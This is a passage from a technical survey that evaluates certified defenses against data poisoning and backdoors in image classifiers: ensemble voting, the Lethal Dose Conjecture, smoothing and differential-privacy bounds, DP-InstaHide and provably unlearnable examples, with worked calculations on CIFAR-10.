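| Finite Aggregation, k = 250 | 4,000 | 55.90% | 46.52% | 37.56% | 15.79% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the voting. An attacker who controls more than half of the $k$ networks decides the result, so no certificate can exceed $k/2$ changes. An altered image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so covering 500 of them would take at least 2,000 parts of 25 images each, and nearly all the networks would have to agree. When Levine and Feizi used 1,000 parts, the average network was right 23.20% of the time and the vote 44.52% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained normally on the whole dataset scores above 90%.

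A prediction without a certificate may still be safe, because the certificate is only a lower limit on the number of changes an attacker needs. The zeros therefore don't mean that Witches' Brew would succeed against these ensembles.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of voting, in which every network votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. In the nine-network example, if the network that voted "frog" scores "dog" above "cat", "dog" wins 7–2 instead of 6–2. The certificate must also rule out attacks that bring a third class into the run-off. The method raised the certified share on CIFAR-10 by up to 4.73 points over Finite Aggregation. A version with better-trained networks gained about 12 to 27 points over earlier methods in some settings, but the limit set by the number of networks still applies.

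Certificates are much larger when the attacker can change only labels. Another version of Levine and Feizi's defense trains every network on all the images without labels and divides only the labels among them. It certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89.02% accuracy. This guarantee doesn't cover clean-label poisons. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) seeks the exact number of changes a prediction withstands instead of a lower bound, but it also covers only changes to labels.

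Training so many networks is also slow. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead bounds how far poisons could move one model's weights during training. Against changed labels on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it computed guarantees in seconds, while an ensemble of 3,000 networks took about 20 hours. The ensemble's guarantees were stronger in every case tested.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

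Small certificates may be unavoidable. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider the most data-efficient way of learning to classify a given test image, and suppose that it needs $n$ clean examples. They conjecture that no defense trained on $N$ examples can then tolerate more than

$$\Theta(N/n)$$

poisons, where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

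If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 68 images has a 50.5% chance of containing no poison, and a sample of 69 has slightly less than a 50% chance. A defense that trains networks on random samples and combines their predictions by vote therefore has to train each network on at most 68 images, or the attacker may control most of the votes.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks, but not for photographs. In the first task, each of $k$ inputs has its own label, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which input. This takes on the order of $k$ clean examples, and an attacker can defeat any defense by poisoning a share of the data on the order of $1/k$. The second task is pure memorization of unrelated inputs, and in the third, each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points.

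If the conjecture is true, voting among networks trained on separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided each network learns as efficiently as possible. Tolerating 1,000 changes among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would require a learner that needs only about 50 images, up to a constant factor. However, the conjecture assumes an attacker who can insert and remove any examples, so a defense may still be able to withstand many more poisons if each one can change its image only slightly.

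Wang and colleagues trained the voting networks with AutoAugment, a ready-made set of stronger augmentations. On CIFAR-10, each network needed about half as many images to reach the same accuracy, so the defender could split the training data into twice as many parts. This roughly doubled the certified number of changes at a similar certified accuracy. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the number more than tripled.

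This gain comes from learning more from each clean image, not from damaging the poisons, so an attacker can't optimize a poison to get around it. Some of the gain may not come from augmentation, though, because the improved networks also trained for 600 epochs instead of 200 and used batches of 16 images instead of 128. Even doubling the largest number in the table that still has certified images gives only 50 altered images, a tenth of the usual budget.

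### Certificates that use the perturbation bound

Voting among networks trained on separate parts of the data gives the same guarantee whether a poison is a faint perturbation or a completely different picture. The guarantee in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) depends on the size of the perturbation. Rose and Oprea train each network on a small random sample of the data and add random noise to the images. A poison can affect a network only if the sample includes it, and even then the noise may hide the perturbation.

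Suppose that a sample contains $s$ poisons, each at a Euclidean distance of at most $r$ from its original, and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The poisons can then change the probability of any outcome by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.35$, which Rose and Oprea used on CIFAR-10, one poison can change the probability by at most 0.52.

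The poisons in Witches' Brew can be much further from their originals. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and all 3,072 values in an image change by 16/255, the distance is 3.48. The formula then gives more than 0.999999, so the noise adds almost no protection beyond what the sampling provides. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern on MNIST, where a limit of $r=1$ gave much larger certificates than sampling alone, but most of that advantage was gone at $r=2$.

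The framework also covers backdoors whose trigger moves the test image by a limited distance, which was 0.5 in the CIFAR-10 tests. Sleeper Agent's 8×8 patch covers 192 values, and changing each by half the brightness scale moves the image by 6.9, far more than the guarantee covers.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was developed to stop a published result from revealing whether a particular person's data went into it. From here on, ε is the privacy parameter and not the perturbation bound. A randomized training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

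$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in U]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in U]+\delta$$

for every set of outcomes $U$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, changing one example can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely than it was. A model that barely reacts to one person's data also barely reacts to one poison.

Yuzhe Ma, Xiaojin Zhu and Justin Hsu turned this into a bound on poisoning in 2019, which Borgnia and colleagues restate in *DP-InstaHide*. Let $J(D)$ be the attacker's expected cost when the victim trains on $D$. For example, the cost could be 1 if the attack fails and 0 if it succeeds, so that $J$ is the probability of failure. When $\delta=0$ and the cost is never negative, an attacker who changes $l$ examples to produce $D'$ can't get below

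$$J(D')\ge e^{-l\varepsilon}\,J(D).$$

Each changed example can reduce the cost to no less than $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times its previous value, and these factors multiply. Altering an image counts as one change here, so a 1% budget on CIFAR-10 means $l=500$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the bound guarantees only about $10^{-217}$ of the original cost, which is effectively no protection. To guarantee half the original cost, the victim would need $\varepsilon=\ln 2/500$, or about 0.0014.

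*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets stronger certificates from private training. It uses the smallest δ that holds for each possible ε, rather than a single pair of ε and δ, which keeps more information about how far poisons can shift the outcome. It also lets the defender combine noise during training with noise on the test image to certify predictions against backdoors with small triggers. The defender has to train many models to estimate how often each class wins.

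The paper also reports a mistake in a privacy-based certificate from 2023, whose analysis didn't account for the fact that more poisons have a larger combined effect on training. A published guarantee can therefore be wrong too, although anyone can find the error by checking the proof, without inventing a new attack.

### DP-InstaHide's theorem

InstaHide was a method for keeping training images private by mixing them and then applying random masks, but other researchers soon broke it. Borgnia and colleagues kept the mixing and replaced the masks with Laplacian noise, which has a formal connection to differential privacy. Their method averages $k$ images chosen at random from $n$, adds noise of scale $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and repeats this until it has $T$ blended images.

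The theorem assumes that any two images are at most 1 apart when the differences between all their pixel values are added up. It then gives $(\varepsilon,0)$-differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon=T\log\!\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\big(e^{1/(k\sigma)}-1\big)\right)\le\frac{T}{k\sigma}.$$

(The paper gives the larger of two expressions, and this one is always the larger.) Borgnia and colleagues conclude that mixing $k$ images makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger. That is true of the simple bound on the right, but not of the exact formula. The table gives ε for 50,000 blends made from 50,000 images.

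| Noise scale σ | No mixing (k = 1) | Four-way mixing (k = 4) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 256,000 | 211 | 1,200-fold |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.14 | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 1.04-fold |

With weak noise, mixing $k$ images reduces ε by far more than a factor of $k$. With strong noise, $e^{1/(k\sigma)}-1$ is close to $1/(k\sigma)$, so ε is close to $T/(n\sigma)$ and $k$ cancels out. Averaging four images, for example, makes each one four times fainter but also puts it in four times as many blends. The gain from mixing therefore disappears where ε is small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

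The large improvement in the first row also depends on the baseline. Without mixing, the method draws one image at random for each output, and the proof adds up the possible privacy loss over all 50,000 draws. Adding noise to each image once and publishing the results is simpler and gives $\varepsilon=1/\sigma$, or 15.9 at this noise level. With 50,000 blends, the theorem's $\varepsilon$ never falls noticeably below that, however many images go into each blend.

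An ε of 211 certifies practically nothing. The bound of Ma, Zhu and Hsu allows a single poison to shrink the objective the attacker minimizes to $10^{-91}$ of its original value, and 500 poisons to about $10^{-45{,}700}$. Reaching $\varepsilon=0.0014$ would take a noise scale of about 720, although pixel values span a range of only 1 from black to white.

Even an ε of 211 is too optimistic for CIFAR-10, because it assumes that two images are at most 1 apart, and images with 3,072 values each can be up to 3,072 apart. Rescaling the images to fit that assumption raises ε to about 600 million. $T$ also counts every blend that the network trains on, so drawing new blends in each of 40 epochs would multiply ε by 40.

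### The noise experiments

In practice, noise worked much better than the theorem guarantees. Borgnia and colleagues added Laplacian noise to several augmentations, at scales from 2/255 to 32/255, and tested them against gradient matching by an attacker who expected the defense. The attack succeeded 20% of the time against MaxUp alone and 0% of the time when noise of scale 16/255 was added.

The theorem doesn't apply to this combination because it covers averages of randomly chosen images, while MaxUp's choices depend on the network's loss. The result is therefore the same kind of evidence as the other augmentation tests. It is consistent with the tests of Friendly Noise, in which random noise of similar strength stopped most gradient-matching attacks.

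Borgnia and colleagues write that their theory predicts the success of mixup with noise "surprisingly well". The theory can predict the trend at most, since ε falls as the noise or the number of mixed images increases. They attribute the gap between theory and practice to differential privacy being a worst-case guarantee, which must hold for any change to an example, including replacing the whole image. The attacks they tested make only faint changes, chosen using an imperfect surrogate model.

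### Guarantees for the data owner

People who publish unlearnable examples want a guarantee in the other direction, that no trainer can learn much from their data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to provide one through the Bayes error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\Big],$$

which is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. If 80% of the images that look a certain way are cats and 20% are dogs, even a perfect classifier will be wrong about a fifth of them.

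The true probabilities are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them from neighboring images. A ResNet-18 turns each image into a list of features, and images with similar features count more towards the estimate. They then change the pixels by up to 8/255, in small steps that raise the estimated Bayes error. This moves images from different classes closer together. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

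The theorem guarantees that, if the steps are small enough, the estimated Bayes error won't end up lower than it started. It doesn't guarantee how much the estimate will rise or how accurate the trainer's model will be. The proof also requires the gradient to change smoothly, but the objective takes a maximum over classes, so its gradient can jump where two classes tie.

The estimate may also be far from the true value. The paper's bound on its error contains the term $C_1/(\sqrt{n}\,\sigma^{d/2})$, where $n$ is the number of images, $d$ is the number of features, $\sigma$ is the width of the neighborhood and $C_1$ is a constant. With 50,000 images, 512 features and $\sigma=0.5$, the term is about $5\times10^{74}\,C_1$. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless unless $C_1$ is below about $2\times10^{-75}$.

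A more basic problem is that the Bayes error of the protected images limits accuracy on those images, while the owner cares about accuracy on clean ones, and the two accuracies can differ greatly. Images protected with error-minimizing noise, for example, should have a low Bayes error, so unlearnability doesn't require a high one. The theorem also doesn't show that a high Bayes error is sufficient.

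The experiments are more encouraging than the theory, particularly when the owner protects only part of the data. A network trained on the clean half of CIFAR-10 scored 91.16%. Adding the other half with error-minimizing noise raised this to 92.51%, but adding it with the new noise lowered it to 69.68%. A trainer who could detect the protected images could leave them out and score 91.16%.

When the owner protected every image, ordinary training reached 28.12% accuracy, higher than the 10% to 20% that many heuristic poisons allow. Adversarial training raised it to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues compare that figure with ordinary training on clean data, which scored about 95%. Other teams reached only about 85% with adversarial training on clean data at a radius of 8/255. If Zhang and colleagues used a similar radius, the protective noise accounts for only about half of the roughly 20-point loss.
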